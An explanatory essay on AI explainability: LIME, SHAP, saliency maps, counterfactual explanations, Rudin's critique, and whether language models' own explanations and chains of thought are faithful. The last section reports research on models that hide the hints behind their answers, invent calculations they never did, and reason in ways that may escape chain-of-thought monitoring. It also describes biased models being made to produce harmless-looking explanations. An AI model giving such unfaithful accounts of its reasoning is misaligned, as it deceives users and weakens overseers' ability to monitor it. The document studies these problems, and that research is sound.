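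The explanation relies on the rule that a missed payment always lowers the score by 40 points, for everybody. One fewer missed payment is not always enough for approval, since somebody with three missed payments and three years in the job would only go from 595 to 635. The whole scorecard can be stated in one sentence: the bank overlooks one missed payment and wants eight years in the job for each further one.

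Now let the bank use a very small network instead. It has one more variable, the number of times the applicant has recently applied for credit elsewhere, and one neuron of the max(0, x) kind:

score = 700 + 5 × years − 40 × applications − 40 × max(0, missed payments − applications)

This is a penalty of 40 points times the number of missed payments or the number of applications, whichever is larger. Ana and Ben have each spent three years in their jobs and missed two payments. Ana has made no other applications and Ben has made two.

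| | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 635 | 635 |
| One missed payment fewer | 675 | 635 |
| One application fewer | not possible | 635 |
| One fewer of each | not possible | 675 |

The bank can truthfully tell Ana that one fewer missed payment would have been enough. Ben has the same score, the same number of missed payments and the same years in the job, but that explanation would be wrong for him. He needed both one fewer missed payment and one fewer application, so the bank can't truthfully give either one alone as the reason.

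Ana's explanation can also stop being true by the time she has acted on it. Suppose she waits for one missed payment to drop off her record and meanwhile applies to two other banks, as someone who has just been refused a loan might. With one missed payment and two applications, her score is back at 635. Under the scorecard, a missed payment would still have lowered her score by 40 points, whatever else she did.

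With a single neuron, the bank could solve the problem by publishing the rule "whichever is larger", but this is much harder with a larger network. Each neuron is either on or off for a given applicant. Among applicants who have the same neurons on, the score is a weighted sum, and a missed payment lowers it by a fixed amount. That amount can change when a neuron switches on or off. Twenty neurons have 2²⁰ on-off patterns, about a million. Many of these can't occur in practice, but in a network with thousands of neurons, a missed payment may still lower the score by a different amount for almost every applicant. The bank can find a true explanation for each applicant by changing their inputs and running the network again, which is known as counterfactual explanation, but it can't assume that the same explanation holds for the next applicant.

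If the network's inputs interact only weakly, a missed payment may lower nearly everyone's score by about 40 points, and the bank could say so after checking. An applicant can't check this, and comparing results with Ben would only confuse Ana.

### Seeing a formula and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people who can see a model's formula are better at noticing when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. Some saw a model with two variables, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. In each group, half could see the weights and half saw only the model's estimate. The researchers built the models to give the same estimates for almost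 all the apartments, so that differences in people's behaviour would come from the presentation.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The others practised on ten apartments. Then, for each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would estimate, saw its estimate and gave their own. The table shows average results for the first ten of these twelve, which were ordinary apartments.

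| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's estimate | Distance between own estimate and the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Two variables, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 |
| Eight variables, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 |
| Two variables, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 |
| Eight variables, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 |

People who could see the short formula were much better at predicting the model's output, while those who could see the long one were worse than people who saw no formula. But being able to predict the model's output did not lead people to follow it more closely, although doing so would have helped because the model was more accurate on these apartments than the participants were.

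The final apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, its estimate was far too high. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated estimate than people who couldn't, although the researchers had expected them to be better at correcting it.

The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole country, gave the same result. In the third, people wrote down their own estimate of each apartment's price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. One possible reason was that people in the earlier experiments had stuck to their guess of the model's output. Those who knew the formula had guessed closer to the inflated figure. So the researchers left out the guessing in the fourth experiment. The disadvantage came back, except among people who saw a message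 warning that the apartment was unusual. The researchers think the weights overloaded people with information, so that they paid less attention to the apartment itself. The results fit that explanation, though the experiments did not measure attention directly.

A loan applicant who sees "two missed payments" on a scorecard may notice at once that one of them belongs to somebody else. The apartment experiments are not evidence against this, because the participants weren't pricing their own homes. But they are evidence against the idea that lay people can check a model's reasoning once they see its formula. A one-line warning that a case was unusual helped participants more than seeing the model's weights did.

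Other experiments with lay people also had mixed results. Schmude and colleagues describe a study by Cheng and others in which interactive explanations and a view of the model's workings both improved people's understanding of a student admissions model. When Bove and others later tried interactive explanations for car insurance, they found the opposite effect. A third team found that lay users preferred pictures to text as explanations, but had trouble reading the pictures correctly. Designers therefore can't rely on what people say they like, and a format that works for admissions needs to be tested again before an insurer uses it.

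### Blaming a simple formula

Organisations can also claim that an algorithm is more complex than it is. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California had its first 5,000 doses of a Covid-19 vaccine. Only seven of its 1,300 residents, the trainee doctors treating Covid patients, were on the list to get one, while administrators and other staff working from home were near the front of the queue. About 100 residents and fellows protested. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) reports that a director told them, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work." According to Analytics India Magazine's *Scapegoating Algorithms*, those in charge blamed a "very complex algorithm".

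Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm was a points formula that people had written by hand. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, describes three categories of points (age, job and state health guidelines) and a maximum score of 3.48. Its entry wrongly lists the technique as "machine learning". Ross and Brodwin explain in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (2020) that the tool followed its instructions and learned nothing from data. The journalist Karen Hao, who had investigated the formula, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that it was "not, in fact, that complex".

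The formula was opaque mostly because it was secret, and disclosure made much of it clear. Stanford declined to discuss the formula, but MIT Technology Review obtained and published a diagram of it. Staff got points for being 65 or over or 25 or under, and for how common Covid was in their type of job and department. GovTech's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* reports that Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, looked at the formula and suggested that it probably gave too much weight to who would become seriously ill and too little to who would catch the virus at work. A 68-year-old doctor who saw patients only by video could rank above a young resident on a Covid ward. Some details remained unclear even after disclosure, and BigDATAwire could not tell how the formula's "prevalence" of Covid differed from its "percent positive".

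The people who wrote the formula presumably understood every line of it, but they still made the mistake. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that this understanding may even have been why they expected the formula to work. He said they could have emailed the staff to ask for each person's job, age and level of training, then looked at the list the formula produced. They would quickly have seen that almost no residents were on it. The chief residents also wrote that Stanford's leaders had admitted the error on the Tuesday but still went ahead with the vaccinations planned for Friday. If so, the leaders were responsible for going ahead.

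Obermeyer objected to people designing an algorithm and then blaming "an error in the algorithm". Surveys about bail by Lima and colleagues suggest why people might do this, since participants blamed AI systems about as much as humans for the same decision. The researchers did not test whether pointing to an algorithm reduces the blame that falls on the official. Blaming the algorithm gave Stanford's leaders little protection, and they apologised and changed the plan on the day of the protest. Outsiders could see from a single diagram that the formula was simple. An organisation with a deep network could make the same excuse and be right that its algorithm was complex, but its managers would still have chosen the network and decided how much to test it.

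## Can a separate explanation method make up for an opaque model?

A bank that wants to keep its neural network can use separate software to explain each decision afterwards. This leaves the network unchanged, so the bank loses no accuracy. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and counterfactual explanations. Each explains something different about a model, and people easily mistake one kind of explanation for another.

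### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It never looks inside the model. To explain one output, the software

1. divides the input into pieces that a person would recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph;
2. makes thousands of copies with random pieces removed;
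3. runs the model on every copy;
4. gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original;
5. fits a weighted sum of a few pieces, perhaps ten, to the model's outputs.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where f is the original model, z runs over the copies, π(z) is a copy's weight and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

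Ribeiro and his colleagues used a separate explanation method, LIME, on a model that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The model was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the model's accuracy was only 57%, while a version trained without many of the misleading words reached 69%. Lay people recruited online were good at picking the better version from the explanations, whereas anyone going by accuracy on the original test would have picked the worse one.

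In a second experiment, the team deliberately trained a bad model on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same pictures, three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change. The result is still good evidence that LIME can help trained people find a crude fault.

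LIME's explanation depends on how close an altered copy of the input must be to the original to count. The two-input network from earlier outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. At (1, 1) it outputs 0, and removing either variable by setting it to 0 raises the output to 1. There are only four possible copies, counting the unaltered one. If the original has a weight of 1 and the copies with one variable removed have a weight of ½ each, the explanation depends on the weight of the copy with both removed.

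| Weight of the copy with both variables removed | LIME's weight for each variable |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| ¼ | −⅓ |
| 1 | 0 |

The first row gives the exact effect of removing one variable. The explanation in the last row does not show that either variable matters. With real data, there is usually no such obvious reason to prefer one setting. The copies are also random. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting the simple model adds its own uncertainty, which users should not overlook.

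### SHAP: dividing the output among the variables

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to define SHAP. The variables are the players and the model's output is the payout. The share of variable i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ].

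Here n is the number of variables, and the sum runs over every set S of variables that doesn't contain i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. The second is the change in the model's output when i is revealed after the variables in S. So φᵢ is the average change in output that i causes when the variables are revealed one at a time in random order.

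With two variables, both weights are ½. At the input (1, 1), with absent variables set to 0, the two-input network gives

- 0 when neither variable is present,
- 1 when only x₁ is present,
- 1 when only x₂ is present,
- 0 when both are present.

So φ₁ = ½ [(1 − 0) + (0 − 1)] = 0, and φ₂ is 0 for the same reason. Both variables get a share of zero, although changing either one changes the output.

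The explanation loses the interaction, which is the last term in the network's formula, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The Shapley value for x₁ is the sum of its own term, which is 1, and half of the interaction, which is −1, so it comes to zero. A reader who sees two zeros can't distinguish this network from one that ignores its inputs.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. Ben's bank counts his missed payments and his recent credit applications, multiplies the larger count by 40, and subtracts the result from his score. He has two of each. Compared with an applicant who has none, he would lose 80 points for either the missed payments or the applications alone, and he loses the same 80 for both together. SHAP therefore assigns −40 to each. Ben needs 25 more points and might conclude that clearing his missed payments would be enough, but doing so would not raise his score.

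The result also depends on what "absent" means. SHAP normally replaces absent variables with values from the data and averages the outputs. If the four input combinations of the small network are equally common, the average output is ½. It stays at ½ when one variable is known and drops to 0 when both are known, so each variable gets −¼ instead of 0. Both figures are calculated correctly, but they compare the same case with different starting points.

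Lundberg and Lee have a good argument for using Shapley values if an explanation must consist of one number per variable. They proved that only these shares satisfy three conditions: the shares and the starting value add up to the model's output, an absent variable gets nothing, and a variable's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the variable contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs. But the proof doesn't show that one number per variable is enough. It isn't enough for the two-input network, although it is for a linear model with independent variables, because there the share is just the variable's weight times its distance from the average.

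SHAP estimates the shares, because computing them exactly for 100 variables would require evaluating about 10³⁰ subsets. One of its methods uses the same kind of regression as LIME, with weights chosen to produce Shapley values.

### Saliency maps

A photograph has too many pixels for a list of numbers to be very useful, so saliency methods show the numbers as a picture. The simplest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the score for a label such as "husky" would change if a pixel changed very slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented such maps.

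The gradient is a crude measure, but it is correct at (1, 1) in the two-input network, where it is −1 for each variable. It works less well where the output barely responds to small changes but would respond to larger ones. Integrated gradients, a later method, addresses this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as an all-black picture, to the actual picture. Another method, guided backpropagation, discards negative values as it works back through the network.

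Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all, using a large image network and several small ones. In one test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network did no better than guessing on new pictures, so a map that explains what a network has learned should look quite different for it than for a network trained on the correct labels.

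Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a method that works from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with GradCAM. The maps from both versions hardly changed even when every parameter was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. With integrated gradients, a person could still make out the bird after much of the network had become random, although the signs of the map's pixel values had changed almost at once.

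This is strong evidence against judging a map by whether it looks sensible, but weaker evidence that a particular method is useless. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a later version of the tests that combined several objects in one picture, and guided backpropagation passed it. Passing doesn't show that a map is accurate, though, because a map can depend on the network and still misrepresent it.

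Saliency maps have also been of little help to their intended users. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews two experiments that tested whether the maps helped people predict what a network would do. They helped slightly in one and not at all in the other. Rudin's example of a dog photograph suggests why. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map of the evidence for "transverse flute". A user who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing.

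### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed the decision. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got it with £45,000.

Finding such an explanation is much like training in reverse. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the parameters, while this search holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the data. It looks for an altered input x′ that minimises

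λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between the altered case and the real one. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the change in every variable, divided by how much that variable typically varies among people. This tends to change a few variables and leave the rest alone, which makes the result easier to communicate.

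How the search measures the distance between the original and changed inputs strongly affects the explanation. Researchers trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then searched for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. When the distance measure ignored how much each variable varies, the search proposed impossible grade averages, such as 8.4 and −1.6, and values for race that matched neither of the two codes in the data. Adjusting the measure brought the grades into a normal range, and restricting race to the two codes fixed the second problem. The search then changed every black student's race to white, which showed that the network treated race as relevant.

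Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race didn't matter, because it describes only one of the ways to change the output. For the same reason, an applicant may receive a counterfactual based on something they can't change, even though changing something they can control would also have worked. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several counterfactuals.

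The smallest change to a photograph that alters a model's output is often barely visible. Such a change is a true counterfactual, but people learn nothing from comparing the original and altered pictures.

### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin's case against post-hoc explanations rests largely on fidelity, or how closely an explanation matches the model. She argues that an explanation that matched perfectly would be equal to the model, so a bank could use the explanation and discard the network. If an explanation is instead wrong 10% of the time, readers can't tell whether it is wrong in their own case. She concludes that they can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the black box either.

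Rudin adds that a surrogate, a second model fitted to imitate the first, can match its outputs while using different variables. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data she has studied, so a surrogate based on race could imitate such a model fairly well. A defendant might then hear that the model predicted an arrest "because they are black", which would be false. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake with COMPAS when it fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

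A counterfactual explanation is not meant to reproduce the whole model, so the first part of this argument doesn't apply to it. "You would have been approved with one fewer missed payment" leaves out nearly everything about the network Ana's bank uses, but it is true, and the bank can confirm it by running the network once with that change.

LIME does approximate the model, though only near one case. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the software can estimate how well the simple model fits the altered copies and show the user the result. In the middle row of the LIME table above, the fitted sum accounts for only 20% of the weighted variation in the network's outputs, so a user who saw that figure would know not to rely on the explanation. A bank could withhold explanations that fit badly. It could also test an explanation by making the change it suggests and running the model again to see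 whether the decision changes.

How much error is acceptable depends on the purpose. A developer who suspects that a model relies on snow can edit the snow out of some pictures and check the new outputs. If one suspicion in ten is unfounded, the developer wastes an afternoon on it. But if a bank sends explanations to 1,000 refused applicants and one in ten is wrong, 100 people get a false reason, and some may spend a year acting on it. Rudin's argument is therefore much stronger for the high-stakes decisions she has in mind than for debugging.

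Her point about race is harder to answer with a fidelity score, because a surrogate that uses the wrong variable can still score very well. To check whether the model itself uses that variable, someone has to change only that variable and see whether the model's output changes. Outsiders usually can't do this with a secret model.

Distrusting an explanation isn't always a reason to distrust the model. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can rely on opaque methods, with little need to explain them, where other methods provide an independent check. A bank can similarly check its predictions against who repaid. But that only supports the model's accuracy, and a refused applicant still doesn't know why they were refused.

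These checks also assume that whoever runs them is honest. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that the owner of a biased model can make both methods produce harmless-looking explanations while the model keeps making biased decisions about real people. They demonstrated this with extremely racist models on several real datasets. So an explanation from a company with something to hide is poor evidence that its model is fair.

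### What an applicant can infer from a SHAP value

Even an honest SHAP value may not support the conclusions people draw from it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods whose shares add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and which treat each variable separately when there are no interactions. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a variable increases a little. For any way of reading the answer off the variable's share,

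(chance of recognising a rising model) + (chance of recognising a falling model) ≤ 1,

where each chance is for the worst model of its kind. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1.

The reason is easiest to see in a model with a single variable. The variable's SHAP value is then the model's output for this person minus the average output. This difference doesn't show whether a small change in the variable would raise or lower the output, just as knowing that you stand 100 metres above the average height of a region doesn't tell you whether your next step will go up or down. The proof uses the same idea. For any model, it is possible to build another that behaves the same way near one case but differs far away, and to choose those differences so that the SHAP value is any number you like.

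The theorem describes the worst case, so it is weak evidence about typical models, and it doesn't apply to linear models, which aren't flexible enough. The team therefore also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each and picking 20 test cases. They varied one variable at a time by up to 10% of its range to find out whether increasing it raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

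People draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The two zeros in the small network show why that doesn't follow. Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out, as a counterfactual search does.

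Another remedy is to give numbers to groups of variables instead of to each variable separately. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate numbers can fail even for very simple functions when variables are correlated, and that group numbers can avoid the problem. For Ben, the bank could report −80 for missed payments and applications together. That would be accurate, but he would still need to know how the two combine.

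### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer reach a more favourable conclusion in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026). They reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its variables, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For SHAP, they computed the shares for many people, plotted each variable's share against its value, and averaged the points into a curve. They then predicted new cases by adding up the curves. They treated LIME similarly. Two other methods produce curves directly. Partial dependence sets a variable to the same value for everyone and averages the outputs, and accumulated local effects is a variant designed for correlated variables.

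The researchers used 13 real datasets and four kinds of black-box model, including a neural network. The SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the models' outputs on new cases, compared with 71% for accumulated local effects, 70% for partial dependence and 54% for LIME. When the researchers shuffled the values within each curve, all four methods did worse than predicting the average, so the score depends on what the explanations contain. LIME's curves had roughly the right shape but were too flat, and rescaling them raised its score to 76%.

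They also tested how well the rebuilt models predicted the real outcomes, using AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box, average of four kinds | 0.917 |
| GAM fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
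| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer read this as mild support for using a black box with explanations, because the black box is more accurate than the GAM and the explanations convey nearly as much as the GAM would. They add that the result doesn't settle the debate with Rudin, which also includes questions such as whether people can contest a decision.

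The black box beats the GAM by 0.017, so it puts about 17 more pairs in the right order out of every 1,000. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this lead to interactions, which separate curves leave out. They prove that when the variables are independent, partial dependence curves are the best possible summary made of separate curves, but that they lose the same information as fitting an additive model in the first place. So a bank that chooses the black box gains a little accuracy, but its explanations leave out the part of the model that produced the gain, whereas the GAM's curves are the whole model.

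AUC also makes the explanations look more faithful than they are. The SHAP predictor's AUC is only 0.022 lower than the black box's, but the predictor misses about a fifth of the variation in the black box's outputs. Two models can rank people almost equally well overall and still disagree about many individuals, and an applicant wants an explanation of the decision they got.

Selbæk and Hammer are also too reassuring about correlated variables. They estimate that correlation lowers fidelity by 1–2% on typical data, but that figure comes from artificial data with a mild correlation. On the real datasets, rescaling the partial dependence curves raised their fidelity from 70% to about 81%, and by the paper's own reasoning, such a gain is a sign of correlation. The same rescaling added less than three points for SHAP, so the problem is much smaller there. They also left out one dataset because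 partial dependence failed so badly on one of its models that the result dominated the averages. They disclose this, and the exclusion is reasonable when comparing averages, but a user would want to know about such failures.

Their most useful result may be about measuring error, since an approximate explanation is safe only if someone can tell how wrong it is. They damaged explanations on purpose and checked whether the intact versions scored better on common quality measures and on their own. The intact version scored better 98% of the time on faithfulness correlation, an established measure, and 97% of the time on theirs. It scored better only about a third of the time on two other measures, which favor explanations that concentrate on a few variables. A company that reported those two measures could make its explanations look better by adding noise to them.

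The study conflicts less with Bilodeau and colleagues than it first seems to. Selbæk and Hammer drew their curves through the SHAP values of many people, and a developer can see from such a curve whether the score tends to rise or fall at a given income. An applicant normally gets only their own values, which are single points without the curve. Even the curves would not be enough for Ben, because his bank's rule can't be expressed as a sum of separate curves.

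## Can a language model explain its own answers?

LIME and SHAP need someone who can run the software, but anyone can ask a chatbot "why?" and get a fluent reply. Such replies are probably the explanations of AI that the public now sees most often. If Ben's bank assessed applications with a language model, the bank could ask the model for a reason and pass it on to Ben. But the model would produce that reason by predicting one token after another, as it does all its text, and nobody would have checked the reason against how the model reached the decision.

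A language model's computation is the arithmetic in its layers that produces each token. Many recent models write reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the user then asks why, the model writes an explanation. The computation produces both texts, but neither is a record of it. Researchers call such a text faithful if it correctly describes what led to the answer, which is the idea of fidelity applied to a model's own words.

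### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method as for the Dallas prompt to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes. One used only rough sizes, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was Haiku's answer.

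The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is the method schools teach, and it gives 95. But when the researchers traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two routes as before.

Another experiment showed that the last-digit route affects Haiku's output. The same internal features were active when Haiku completed a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose publication year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. Their graphs leave out much of the computation, so the researchers can't rule out that Haiku also carried a 1 somewhere. But they found no sign that its explanation came from observing such a step.

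Haiku learned to explain addition differently from how it learned to add. In its training text, people explaining sums usually describe carrying the 1, so a model that predicts such text well will describe it too. No text described the parameters that would let the model produce the right digits without writing out any steps, so training had to find them. Ordinary training doesn't compare the model's explanation with its computation, and a plausible explanation matches what a person would write equally well whether or not it is true of the model.

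### Testing the reasoning before the answer

Reasoning text is more likely to be faithful, because the model uses it to reach its answer. As Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step. On a hard problem, it writes down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input for the next step, much as a person uses scratch paper.

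A language model's written reasoning can describe work the model never did. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found internal features for the square root of 64, so the written reasoning reflected how Claude got the answer. But when Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When they also gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to the hinted number.

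Researchers usually can't look inside a model like this, so they plant a hint and see whether the reasoning text mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In one of their tests, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the correct answer to every example in the prompt was the first option, and models went on to favour the first option themselves. Their reasoning text did not mention the pattern. The version that researchers now use most has four steps:

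1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changes to that option.
4. Count how often the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge what changed their answers. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so reasoning that looks thorough is not a sign of honesty. When Anthropic trained models in a setting that rewarded using hints, the models used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

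Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, which produced 10,276 answers that changed to match a hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with a range from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that its score rose because the new hints were more explicit and the test for acknowledgement was broader, and that the model may also have been updated. A model's score therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

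The choice of judge also made a large difference. Young had one language model judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and sent only the texts without them to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
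| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor makes sense because a text can mention the professor's opinion and then argue for the same option on other grounds. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge may not. Young did not check either method against human judgements. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, since Young asked each question only once with each hint and once without, and a small change in wording can alter a model's answer. The percentages are therefore rough, but they leave little doubt that models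 often omit something that affected their answer.

Users who read only the final answer learn even less. By a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information. That seems too strong, because the prompt only asked the model to choose an option, and a short answer doesn't need to mention a hint.

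Planted hints are artificial, but unfaithful reasoning also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that answered "yes" to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and gave reasons each time. The highest rate was 13%, for one commercial model, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning at length. The test detects only reasoning that leads to a contradiction, so a low rate doesn't show that a model's other reasoning was faithful.

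### When a model needs its reasoning

Hint tests are a hard test of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, because the model can follow a hint to choose option B without writing anything down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes earlier research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. It also cites a finding that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

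Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by inserting an error and checking whether the model's later text follows it. If the error carries through to the answer, the model is using the text. If the answer stays the same, the text may have little effect on it, although the model could also have noticed the error and ignored it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used this method and found that whether a model uses its reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task.

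Incomplete reasoning text can still help people detect misbehaviour. Hashim notes that OpenAI has reported catching a model misbehaving during training by monitoring what it wrote. But this depends on models continuing to need to write out their reasoning. In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more computation before it writes anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki said the company was committed to keeping that reasoning interpretable, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026).

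### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests are becoming less informative because hints mislead newer models less often. They propose a more practical test. If an explanation correctly describes how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

They gave 18 models records from seven datasets, for example a patient's details with the question of whether the patient had heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer for another real record that differed in one or two variables, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

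(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it),

so if an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it delivers 9 of the 30 points available, or 30%.

Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. This is good evidence that self-explanations usually contain real information about a model's behavior. But 5–15% of them were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so the principle did not decide the outcome. Explanations helped least on such dilemmas, with an average score of 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes.

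A model's explanation can also be useful without drawing on any special knowledge the model has of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other four families. So a model with no access to GPT-5's computation could provide almost nine-tenths of the benefit. The researchers emphasise the remaining difference, which was consistent across families, and see it as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own workings.

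Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for that access more directly and did not find it. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and also trained each model on the other's data. Both models improved, but neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. This suggests that any such access contributes little to most explanations. It doesn't refute the result from Mayne and colleagues, who tested larger models and found an advantage of only a few points.

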